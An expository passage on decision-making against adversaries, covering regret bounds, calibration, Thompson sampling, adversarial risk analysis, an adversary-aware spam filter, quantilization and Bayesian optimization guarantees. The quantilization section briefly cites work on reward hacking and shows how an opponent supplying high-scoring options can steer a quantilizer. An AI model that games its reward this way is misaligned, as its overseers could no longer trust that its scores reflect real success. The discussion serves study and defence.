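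A richer prior does far better. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to 1,000 possibilities: the bias never changes, or it changes once, after any of the first 999 observations. Her total loss is then at most log 1,000 + 2 log 501, or about 19 nats. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) studies mixtures that allow many changes. In one, the bias changes at the midpoint with probability 1/2, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. A single change exactly halfway has a prior probability of 1/8 and adds only about 2 nats to the loss, while changes elsewhere add more. Genewein and colleagues also found that neural networks trained to minimize log loss on such sequences came close to these Bayesian mixtures.

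No prior can guarantee a low absolute loss. Ryabko describes an adversary who always produces the outcome that the forecaster considers less likely. Against this adversary, any forecaster loses at least 0.69 nats per observation, which is no better than predicting 50% every time. She can only guarantee that she will do nearly as well as some chosen set of alternatives.

Choosing which alternatives to include in the set is hard. Ryabko proves that if the set contains the process that generates the data, some mixture over the set does nearly as well as any predictor, with an excess loss that grows only logarithmically. If the process lies outside the set, every Bayesian mixture over the set can have regret that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, even though some other predictor's average regret shrinks to zero. This can happen only when the set is too large for a prior to give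 every member a positive weight, so it doesn't contradict the log(1/wₕ) bound. Ryabko concludes that it is better to use a set large enough to include the true process. That advice requires realizability again, which is hard to ensure when an adversary who can write anything generates the data.

### Good forecasts and bad bets

Low log loss doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider someone who must bet each day on a one or a zero. A bet on one wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet on zero wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. She should therefore bet on one whenever its probability is at least 10%.

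Suppose the bettor takes her probabilities from the uniform mixture over coin biases. The adversary writes a zero whenever the forecast probability of a one is at least 10%, and a one whenever it is lower. This produces nine zeros, then a one, over and over. After 1,000 days the mixture's log-loss regret is only 3.7 nats, but the bettor has lost every bet, for a total loss of 180. Betting on one every day, or on zero every day, would have broken even. The forecasts were mostly close to the true frequency of 10%, so their errors added little to the log loss. But every forecast was on the wrong side of 10%, and her bet depends only on which side the forecast is on.

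Other ways of scoring forecasts have the same weakness. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the first half of the outcomes are ones and the rest are zeros. One forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is right on 80% of days in each half, while another always says 50%. The first has the lower mean squared error, 0.20 against 0.25. Yet the bettor earns 0.3 a day by following the first and 0.4 by following the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that low regret on any one bounded scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities can't protect every decision maker.

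Calibration protects decision makers who rely on the forecasts. If events happen about as often as predicted, nobody with bounded stakes can do much better by using the overall frequency instead. But no method can limit the growth of total calibration error to √T over T days against every adversary. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore target the decision makers' regret directly. They construct a randomized forecaster that limits the growth of regret to √T for any bounded stakes.

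*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a method whose regret grows only as log T for smooth losses such as squared error, and roughly as √T for all other bounded losses. For yes-or-no outcomes, the forecaster announces the past frequency plus random noise, whose size on day t is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so the adversary can no longer tell which side of 10% the next forecast will fall on.

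### Exponential weights

The adversary won every bet by working out in advance what the bettor would do. The same method works in a game where the guesser predicts whether each outcome will be zero or one. Against any deterministic guesser, Bayesian or not, the adversary produces the opposite of each guess, so the guesser makes 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. On the same sequence, the better of "always one" and "always zero" makes at most 500. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of someone who guesses whichever outcome has been more common so far and chooses zero when there is a tie. If the sequence alternates one, zero, one, zero, this guesser is wrong every time.

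The guesser needs a mixed strategy, which is a deliberate random choice with set probabilities. The best-known method is exponential weights. It chooses among N experts, which may be hypotheses or any other sources of advice, and follows each with a probability proportional to

exp(−η × the expert's total loss so far).

The number η is the learning rate. If the loss is log loss, exp(−loss) is the likelihood, so η = 1 gives exactly the Bayesian posterior and a smaller η gives a tempered one. For losses between 0 and 1 over T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin prove that the expected regret is at most

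(log N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the log(1/wₕ) penalty from before, divided by η because the learner moves more slowly towards the best expert when the rate is low. The second arises because the learner must follow one expert at random and can't blend their advice as a log-loss forecaster can, which adds at most η/8 to the loss per round. With a high rate, the adversary can swing the weights back and forth and exploit each swing.

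The best balance is η = √(8 log N / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T log N / 2). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.07 and the regret is at most 186, or less than 2% of the rounds. Setting η = 1, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, would guarantee only that the regret is at most 1,257. These guarantees hold even if the adversary knows the probabilities, as long as it doesn't know the outcome of the current random draw.

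When the loss is the number of mistakes, no method can in general improve on the √(T log N) regret rate, whereas the log-loss regret stayed at 6.9 nats forever. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, trace this difference to the loss function. Vovk had already shown that a fixed total regret is possible only for "mixable" losses. Roughly, a loss is mixable if a learner can always replace a weighted group of experts with a single prediction whose loss is low enough whatever the outcome. Log loss is mixable, and so is squared error on a bounded range, but the number of mistakes isn't. Bayesian updating is the special case of Vovk's general method for log loss, so its strongest guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to decisions based on a posterior.

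### Thompson sampling against an adversary

A Bayesian can also use her own uncertainty as a source of randomness. In Thompson sampling, she draws one hypothesis from her posterior and acts as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour, 2019) applies this to the guessing game. The learner starts with a uniform prior over coin biases, draws a bias from the posterior each round, and guesses 1 if the bias is above 1/2.

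Lewi and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than √T. Among sequences with equal numbers of ones and zeros, the worst keep returning to a tie, such as one, zero, one, zero. On 1,000 such outcomes, the learner makes about 512 mistakes on average, while a deterministic majority guesser can make 1,000. The easiest sequence is 500 ones followed by 500 zeros, on which she makes about 489 mistakes. Nearly all of them come in the second half, so she can again have low regret while being wrong for hundreds of rounds in a row.

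The result also holds for unequal stakes, where the learner compares the sampled bias with a threshold other than 1/2. So if the bettor who lost 180 had acted on a bias sampled from her posterior instead of on the posterior mean, her regret would have grown only as √T.

Thompson sampling is more fragile when the learner sees only the reward of the action she took. Xu, Wang and Singh point out in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that an attacker can make the best action look bad by altering a few rewards. The learner then rarely tries that action again, so she gets little evidence to correct her estimate. If she knows that the alterations total at most C, she can add C/(k + 1) to the estimated value of an action she has tried k times, as though the attacker had used all of C to make that action look worse. Xu and colleagues prove that her regret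 over T rounds is then at most of order √(NT log N) + NC for N actions. Like the guarantees of robust statistics, this one weakens as C grows.

Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, study the setting in which the learner sees what every action would have earned. They put the prior on the adversary's future moves. Before each choice, the learner draws imaginary rewards for all the remaining rounds, adds them to what each action has earned so far, and picks the action with the highest total. The imaginary rewards easily outweigh a small lead early in the game, but the same lead usually decides the choice near the end, when few rounds remain.

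Terenin and Negrea split her regret into two parts. The prior regret is what she would expect to suffer if the imaginary adversary were real. The excess regret is the additional amount she suffers because the real adversary behaves differently. Suppose there are N actions with rewards between −1 and 1, and the imaginary rewards are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then

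prior regret ≤ σ√(2T log N), and excess regret ≤ (2/σ)√(2T log N).

If she imagines a wilder adversary, she expects more regret, but the real adversary can add less to it. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at σ = √2, where it equals 4√(T log N). The paper states a total of 2√(T log N), which doesn't follow from these bounds, but either total gives the same rate as exponential weights. The paper also proves a √T rate when the actions are all the points between 0 and 1 and the rewards can't change too abruptly between nearby points. The prior there is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that is common in Bayesian optimization.

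The imaginary rewards are independent from round to round, so observing the real adversary never changes what the learner expects it to do next. Past rewards matter only because they count towards each action's total. The result therefore doesn't show that a Bayesian can handle an adversary simply by having beliefs about it. Terenin and Negrea chose the prior for the regret it guarantees, and it need not resemble any real opponent. They took the idea from Gravin and colleagues' 2016 analysis of a three-action game, where the learner's equilibrium strategy was Thompson sampling against the strongest possible adversary.

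### When the adversary reacts to the learner

Regret compares the learner with alternatives on the same sequence. This comparison is fair if her actions don't affect the data. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where they don't, with the stock market, where other traders respond to what she does. If those traders would have responded differently to another strategy, that strategy's performance on the recorded data doesn't show how well it would have done.

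*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an extreme example. If the learner's first action is A, every action incurs a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, no action ever incurs a loss. A learner who starts with A with probability one half loses about 500 on average over 1,000 rounds, though she would have lost nothing by always choosing another action. Yet her ordinary regret is zero, because all actions incur the same loss in any given round. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into assigning every action the same high loss.

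They propose measuring policy regret instead. This compares the learner's loss with what she would have lost by playing one fixed action from the start, with the adversary reacting to that action. No learner can keep policy regret low against every adversary, because a single early mistake may be impossible to undo.

Exponential weights is vulnerable too. In one of their examples, the learner uses a version designed for learners who see only their own losses, and the adversary sets each action's loss equal to the probability that the algorithm currently gives it. The algorithm drifts towards choosing uniformly, so with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. If the learner had stuck to any one action, its average loss would have shrunk to zero.

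Low policy regret is possible if the adversary reacts only to the learner's last m actions. The learner divides the game into blocks longer than m, repeats one action throughout each block, and updates on the block's average loss. Most of that average comes from rounds after the adversary has adjusted to the repeated action. For a finite set of actions, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret that grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. This is worse than √T, but the average regret per round still goes to zero. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes the same kind of limited memory for opponents who respond to a learner's whole policy.

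Proxies often face this kind of reaction. Suppose a regulator chooses each year among ten metrics for grading firms, and the firms learn to game whichever metric she used the year before. The unused metrics look accurate in her records because no firm had a reason to game them. Ordinary regret compares her results with those records, while policy regret compares them with the results she would have had if she had used one metric every year. She could learn what those results would be by keeping each metric for several years. But she would also need to inspect some firms directly, because she can keep regret low only on losses she observes. If she sees only the firms' grades, her regret on grades can be low even if the firms have not improved.

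## Can a Bayesian protect itself by modelling the opponent?

A regulator who keeps each metric for several years can find out how firms react to it, but someone who must decide before seeing any reaction has to predict it. A Bayesian would naturally treat the opponent as one more unknown, assign probabilities to what the opponent wants and how he thinks, work out what he will probably do, and choose the best response.

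### One guard and two gates

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates each night. She catches any smuggler who uses that gate and misses any who uses the other. Past smugglers used gate A 70% of the time.

If the guard treats that frequency as fixed, she should watch A every night and expect to catch 70%. But smugglers who have noticed where she stands will use B, and she will catch none of them. Updating the frequency helps only slowly. If the 70% comes from 100 smugglers and all the later ones use B, another 40 will get through before her counts for the two gates are equal. The smugglers can then switch back to A.

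The game-theoretic solution is an equilibrium. If smugglers care only about getting through, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose a gate by tossing a fair coin. The guard then catches half of the smugglers, and no smuggler can lower that figure by choosing differently.

In a third approach, adversarial risk analysis, the guard puts a probability distribution on the smuggler's goals, beliefs and reasoning, and uses it to forecast what he will do. Suppose she forecasts a 60% chance that he will use B. She then watches B every night and catches him 60% of the time if her forecast is right. If the smuggler foresees this, he uses A and she never catches him.

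| Guard's policy | Smugglers use A 70% of the time | Smugglers use B 60% of the time | Smugglers know her policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Always watch B | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Watch A with probability 60% | 54% | 48% | 40% |

Flipping a coin is the only policy that guarantees a catch rate of one half, but it gives up 20 percentage points against smugglers who keep their old habits.

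### The least favourable prior

A guard who fears the worst wants the policy with the highest guaranteed catch rate. If she and the smuggler each have finitely many choices and one side's gain is the other's loss, then by the minimax theorem, the highest rate she can guarantee by randomizing equals the lowest rate the smuggler can hold her to by randomizing. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and El-Amine (2021) notes in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* that he is often called the founder of game theory because of that proof.

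The minimax theorem also has a Bayesian reading. If the guard believes that the smuggler will use A with probability p, her best choice catches him with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is 70% when p is 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 50% when p is 0.5. Statisticians call a prior "least favourable" if it makes the best achievable expected result as poor as possible. The theorem implies that the best result the guard can guarantee equals a Bayesian's expected result under this prior, and that the minimax policy is among the optimal policies for that prior.

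Now suppose searches at B find the goods only half the time. If the smuggler uses A with probability p, watching A catches him with probability p, and watching B catches him with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal at p = 1/3, so that is the least favourable prior. The guard can guarantee a catch rate of one third by watching A on a third of nights and B on the rest. She catches a third of the smugglers at A, and at B she catches half of two thirds, which is also a third.

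The Bayesian and worst-case answers only partly agree. Under the least favourable prior, every policy has the same expected result, including watching A every night, so the prior allows the guard to randomize but gives her no reason to. Her reason to randomize comes from asking what the smuggler would do if he knew her policy. A least favourable prior also need not describe any real smuggler. Terenin and Negrea similarly chose their prior over an online adversary's moves for the guarantee it gave.

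### Simulating the opponent

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst takes one player's side. She needs that player's utilities, the probability of each outcome given what both sides do, and a probability for each action the opponent might take. The last is usually the hardest to obtain. She gets it by solving the opponent's decision problem from his point of view, using a probability distribution for everything about him that she doesn't know.

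Suppose the guard is unsure how much the smuggler gains at each gate and what probability, r, he assigns to her watching A. She thinks there is a 40% chance that both gates are equally profitable for him and a 60% chance that B requires a detour that halves his profit. She expects him to suspect that she favours A, so she considers every value of r from 1/3 to 1 equally likely.

Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, set out a simulation for problems of this kind. Applied to the gates, it works as follows:

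1. Draw an imaginary smuggler, with a profit at each gate and a value of r.
2. Work out which gate gives him the higher expected profit. This is 1 − r at gate A, and at gate B it is r without the detour or r/2 with it.
3. Repeat many times. The share of imaginary smugglers who choose B is the forecast.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility under that forecast.

A smuggler with r = 0.6 and no detour uses B, because B is worth 0.6 to him and A is worth 0.4. With a detour, B is worth only 0.3, so he uses A. Smugglers without a detour choose B when r is above 1/2, which happens in 75% of draws. Those with a detour choose B when r is above 2/3, which happens in 50%. The forecast for B is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 60%.

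This forecast reverses the decision based on the historical record, but it depends on a guess about what the smuggler believes. If the guard had considered every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely, the forecast for B would have been 40%, and she would have watched A.

Banks and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the outcome once both sides have acted, uncertainty about the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, and uncertainty about how he reaches his decisions, which they call concept uncertainty. The guard can also assign probabilities to the ways he might reason. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he follows the old habit (B 30% of the time), that he expects her to stand at A as usual (always B), or that he plays the equilibrium (B half the time). Her overall probability that he chooses B is again 60%.

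If the game repeats, the guard can update these probabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Two ordinary learning programs, each treating the other as part of a fixed environment, converged poorly. When one of them instead estimated its opponent's moves from their past frequencies, it reached its preferred equilibrium. The opponent was still an ordinary learner and did not model the other program in return.

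*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) studies a convoy that must choose a route under threat from an opponent. It puts a prior on the opponent's type and also reports an advantage from adversarial risk analysis. For simplicity, it assumes that the opponent knows all the payoffs and costs.

### "I think that you think"

The guard guessed r, the smuggler's belief about where she would stand. To do better than guess, she would have to model how he models her. She would then also have to model what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end.

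Level-k reasoning stops this regress at a chosen depth. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, and a player at any higher level responds to an opponent one level below. If a level-0 guard watches A out of routine, a level-1 smuggler uses B and a level-2 guard watches B. A level-3 smuggler then uses A, and a level-4 guard watches A again.

The recommended gate keeps alternating, so thinking further doesn't bring the guard closer to a stable answer. She needs to be exactly one level above the smuggler, or ahead by another number of levels that happens to give the same gate. Against a level-1 smuggler, a level-2 guard always catches him, but a level-4 guard never does, just like the level-0 guard who didn't think at all.

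According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. This is useful if the smuggler is an ordinary person, but less so if he is a specialist or a computer program. Banks and colleagues think it more natural to stop when the analyst has no further information, and to use a non-informative prior for whatever remains. At the gates, a prior that treats both the smuggler's choices as equally likely is also the least favourable prior and leaves the guard indifferent.

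### What the players know about each other

Game theory handles the regress by assuming an equilibrium, in which each side's beliefs about the other's strategy are correct. The usual justification is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely.

In 1967 John Harsanyi extended this approach to players with private information. Each player has a type, which determines their payoffs and beliefs. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for the others' types, and everyone knows these probabilities, which form the common prior. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy for every type they might be, and no player of any type could gain by changing only their own strategy.

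Suppose it is common knowledge that 40% of smugglers have no detour and 60% do. In equilibrium, the guard watches A on two thirds of nights. A smuggler with a detour expects a profit of 1/3 at either gate, so he is indifferent. One without a detour expects 2/3 at B and 1/3 at A, so he always uses B. If one in six of the smugglers with a detour also use B, half of all smugglers use each gate, so the guard has no reason to change and again catches half.

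The guard who used adversarial risk analysis started with the same 40% and 60%, but didn't assume that the smuggler knew these figures. Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, say that the method avoids the drawbacks of two older approaches. Ordinary decision theory treats opponents as non-strategic, and Bayesian game theory requires common knowledge, which competitors often have strong reasons to prevent.

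Dropping the assumption of common knowledge also reduces the work. For a basic game with n players, Joshi and colleagues count n − 1 probability distributions for adversarial risk analysis and n × (n − 1) for Bayesian game theory, or 9 and 90 with ten players. Banks and colleagues show that the two methods still recommend the same decision when the defender acts first and the attacker sees what she has done before he responds.

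The disagreement behind these methods is older than the methods themselves. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued for a subjective view of probability in games, under which a player should assign probabilities to the other players' actions, as to anything else she is unsure about, and maximize expected utility. They thought the search for "solution concepts" had blurred the distinction between how people should play and how they do play. They also considered whether a game repeats more important than whether it has two players or many.

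Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Even when they don't expect complete rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

That information is valuable only if it is true. If past smugglers had played the equilibrium, each would have used A with probability one half, and the chance of at least 70 out of 100 using it would be about 1 in 25,000. So if the guard's records are complete, she has good evidence that the smugglers weren't playing the equilibrium. But if the records list only the smugglers whom guards caught, they may mostly reflect where the guards stood. Guards who watched A on 70% of nights would have made 70% of their catches there even if smugglers had used both gates equally.

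Kadane and Larkey's approach does not specify where the probabilities should come from. Banks and colleagues present adversarial risk analysis as the first formal method for producing them. The method replaces one hard question with several easier ones, but the guard's answer still depended on r, and she had no data on r.

### When does randomizing help?

A Bayesian ordinarily has no reason to randomize. If the smuggler will use B with probability 60% whatever the guard does, watching B catches the smuggler 60% of the time, watching A 40%, and any random mixture of the two between 40% and 60%. In general, the expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the options, so it can't exceed the highest of them. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2021) calls this argument persuasive. It allows randomizing essentially only to break ties, but Icard also identifies other reasons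 to randomize, including one based on limited memory.

The argument assumes that the smuggler's behaviour doesn't depend on how the guard chooses. If he can predict her policy, the 60% applies only to some of her policies. He will use A if she always watches B, but he can't gain by predicting her policy if she chooses by flipping a fair coin.

This reasoning is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Suppose the guard thinks the smuggler can predict her policy with probability g, and that otherwise he uses gate B with probability 60%. If she always watches B, she expects to catch him with probability 0.6 × (1 − g). If she tosses a fair coin to choose a gate, she expects to catch him with probability 0.5. The coin is better whenever g exceeds 1/6, so a fairly small suspicion is enough to justify randomizing. No other mixture beats the better of these two policies. She must keep the result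 secret, because a smuggler who sees her walk to gate B will use gate A.

The buyer of machine parts had the same reason to insist on drawing parts at random. *In Defense of Randomization* considers a decision maker who relies on a sample that someone else collects. Letting that person choose freely causes problems, and she maximizes her expected utility by requiring a random sample.

*The Power of Noise* uses games and worst-case analysis to argue that people should stop being fully Bayesian in at least some situations. The guard's example suggests a milder conclusion, since she remained Bayesian and included the smuggler's ability to predict her in her calculation. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski also treats game-theoretic reasoning as more or less part of Bayesian thought.

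### A spam filter that expects an attack

In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial risk analysis on spam. They used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each contained. They trained a standard naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the emails and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message, ideally a word common in legitimate mail.

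The adversary-aware filter considers every message that the spammer could have turned into the one received. It weights each possible original by how common such spam is and by the probability that the spammer would have made that change. It estimates this probability by simulating spammers with different gains, costs, attitudes to risk and beliefs about what the filter will block.

| Filter | Accuracy | Share of spam missed |
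|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | 76.1% | 50% |
| Adversary-aware filter, under attack | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The adversary-aware filter wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate emails. Naive Bayes's accuracy on clean data implies that it wrongly blocked about 6.5%, so the published figure of 68% must be a misprint.

The adversary-aware filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did on clean data. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the filter predicts that the spammer will alter nearly every message, because adding a word takes little effort. It therefore gives little weight to a suspicious-looking email being unaltered spam, and so blocks fewer legitimate emails. This benefit depends on the spammer behaving as predicted, and the filter might let through more unaltered spam if the spammer stopped adding words.

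The main test was favourable to the filter because the spammer's actual gains, costs and attitude to risk were the averages that the filter assumed. Naveiro and colleagues then varied the spammer's estimate of the chance that the filter would block each message. The filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in all of these tests. A game-theoretic filter that assumed one exact value for this estimate did about as well when the spammer's estimate was close to that value, but worse when it was far from it. Allowing for uncertainty therefore helped, although allowing for too much reduced accuracy when the spammer behaved as expected.

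They also let the spammer add two words and tested a faster, approximate version of the filter on three email collections. Its accuracy was 90%, 82% and 96%, compared with 72%, 53% and 80% for naive Bayes, which missed all the spam in two of the collections.

No spammer in these tests made a kind of change that the filter's model left out. With no limit on the changes, 54 words would allow about 18 quadrillion possible originals for each message, so the filter has to assume some limit. El-Amine shows how quickly the amount of computation can grow in a different problem, where two sides divide their resources among several targets. With El-Amine's settings, an exact solution takes about a million calculations for two targets and 10 quadrillion for five. Approximations can reduce this greatly, but simulating an opponent who can compute more than the defender is harder.

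### Choosing at random from the best options

The guard could find the right mixture because she had two options and knew what each could achieve. Someone who searches a million options with unknown errors can't calculate an equilibrium, and picking one at random would waste the search. Quantilization is a compromise that the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximizing. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the AI safety organisation where Taylor worked, describes the method. Quantilization starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

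If the trusted distribution gives an action probability γ(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability γ(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and never otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought of,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

Choosing from the top 10% can therefore multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost this way.

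In the earlier search over a million options, 100 had very noisy scores, and a reasoner who didn't know this nearly always picked one of them. Suppose she instead picks at random from the top fraction q, and the trusted distribution makes all million options equally likely. The bound then limits her chance of picking one of the 100 to 0.01% divided by q.

| Fraction chosen from | Bound on the chance of a noisy option | Actual chance | Average true value |
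|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 3% | 2.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Top 0.001% | no limit | almost 100% | 0.17 |

Picking the option with the highest score gave an average true value of 0.25. Choosing from the top 0.1% does about nine times better, without any knowledge of which options are noisy or even that noisy options exist. A Bayesian who knew that one option in 10,000 was noisy could do better still and average about 2.8.

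Someone has to choose q, however, and could choose badly. In the table, reducing q improves the result at first, but the benefit disappears within two further steps. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting q can seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, also notes that the right fraction and the right distribution are difficult to choose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves limits on the regret of a similar agent when some rewards are false, but finds that the strength of these limits depends heavily on assumptions, such as how common truly high rewards are.

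Demski likes quantilization because it links safety to knowledge: the more certain someone is about the objective, the harder she can safely optimize.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the bound allows a quantilizer that uses the top 1% to cause an average of one every 10,000 decisions. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to use quantilization in the agents it builds.

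An opponent can also attack the trusted distribution. If he supplies a share ε of the options and makes them all score highly, the quantilizer picks one of his with probability ε/q, or every time if ε is at least q. With q at 1%, he can control the choice by supplying just 1% of the options.

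## What do the guarantees for Bayesian optimization assume?

A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad score by searching less hard. Bayesian optimization instead always picks the option with the highest optimistic score, yet it provably does well under certain conditions. This works because it measures each option it picks before picking the next. Engineers use it when measurements are expensive, for example to tune a robot's controls or to find new drugs.

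The protein engineer trained her model once and then searched it. Suppose she now measures one protein at a time, updates her model after each result, and uses the updated model to choose the next protein.

### A model of the whole function

Her surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the values of any finite group of options as jointly normal. The kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between the values of two options. It reflects how smooth she expects the unknown function to be, because when similar options have a high covariance, she expects their values to be close.

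Suppose every protein's value has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and measurement noise has variance σ². She measures protein A and gets the result y. For any protein x, the posterior is then normal with

mean μ(x) = k(x, A) × y / (1 + σ²) and variance s(x)² = 1 − k(x, A)² / (1 + σ²).

With more measurements, these formulas use matrices but work the same way. The variance depends on where she has measured and not on the results, so a surprising result doesn't make her less certain.

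*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analysed the Gaussian process upper confidence bound rule (GP-UCB). It picks the option with the highest μ(x) + √β × s(x), where β controls how much uncertainty counts in an option's favour. The table uses σ² = 0.25, y = 2 and √β = 3.

| Protein | Covariance with A | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
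|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already measured | 1 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 2.94 |
| B, a relative of A | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| C, unrelated | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The engineer measures B next. If she always chose the option with the highest mean, she would measure A again. Srinivas and colleagues note that this greedy rule tends to get stuck on a minor peak.

### Why the search succeeds

The proof starts by putting a confidence band around each option's estimate, from μ(x) − √β × s(x) to μ(x) + √β × s(x). Srinivas and colleagues choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option's true value lies inside its band in every round. For N options in round t, they set

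β = 2 log(N × t² × π² / (6δ)).

With a million options and δ = 5%, √β is 5.9 in the first round and 7.9 in round 1,000. The multiplier for a 95% interval on a single option is 1.96, so covering a million options for a thousand rounds makes the bands only about four times as wide. These bands bound the error for all options and rounds at once, as a search requires. The bound holds even though the engineer's choices depend on earlier results, because she conditions on all of those results.

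The bands can be this narrow only because normal distributions have thin tails. If the errors followed Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, about 370 of the million options would lie outside bands of 7.9 standard deviations.

The best option's true value is at most its upper limit, which is at most the chosen option's upper limit, because the rule picks the option with the highest upper limit. The chosen option's true value is at least its lower limit. So the regret in that round, which is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's, is at most the width of the chosen option's band, 2√β × s(x).

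A bad choice is therefore possible only where the band is wide, and measuring there teaches the engineer a lot. A measurement of an option with standard deviation s(x) provides ½ log(1 + s(x)²/σ²) nats of information about the function. Let γ be the most information that any T measurements could provide, known as the maximum information gain. The engineer can't keep choosing wide bands without exceeding γ, and Srinivas and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

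total regret after T rounds ≤ √(8 × T × β × γ / log(1 + 1/σ²)),

with β taken at round T. If γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per round goes to zero.

The kernel determines how fast γ grows. With a noise variance of 1, measuring 1,000 unrelated options gives 347 nats of information, while measuring the same option 1,000 times gives 3.5. A smooth kernel makes nearby options informative about each other, so γ lies between the two. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, γ grows only as (log T)^(d+1) in d dimensions.

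The constants are loose. With a million options, a noise variance of 1 and γ = 20, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 3.8 per round. That is almost no guarantee, since the best of a million independent options has a value of only about 4.9. If γ has risen to 80 after a million rounds, the bound is 0.29 per round. In their simulations, Srinivas and colleagues got better results by dividing β by five, a change their theorem does not cover.

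### Sharper rates

The bound allows for the most informative set of T measurements the engineer could make. In practice, GP-UCB soon concentrates on options near the maximum, and measurements there provide less information because the options' values are closely related. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) uses this clustering to prove that regret under the squared exponential kernel grows no faster than √T × log T, which removes a factor of (log T)^(d/2) from the earlier bound.

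The improvement is larger for Matérn kernels, a family in which a parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. In three dimensions with ν = 3, the earlier bound grows as T^(2/3) and Iwazaki's as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Other researchers had already shown that no method can do better than √T on one-dimensional problems.

Iwazaki notes that the constants in the result depend on features of the particular function, such as how far its highest peak rises above the next, and may grow quickly with the number of dimensions. Iwazaki also notes that the theorem holds only with high probability and doesn't bound the expected regret.

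### What the proof uses

Iwazaki, like Srinivas and colleagues in their main theorems, assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process used as the prior. This strong form of realizability means that the engineer's kernel correctly describes how the values of related proteins vary together, so her posterior probabilities are the true ones.

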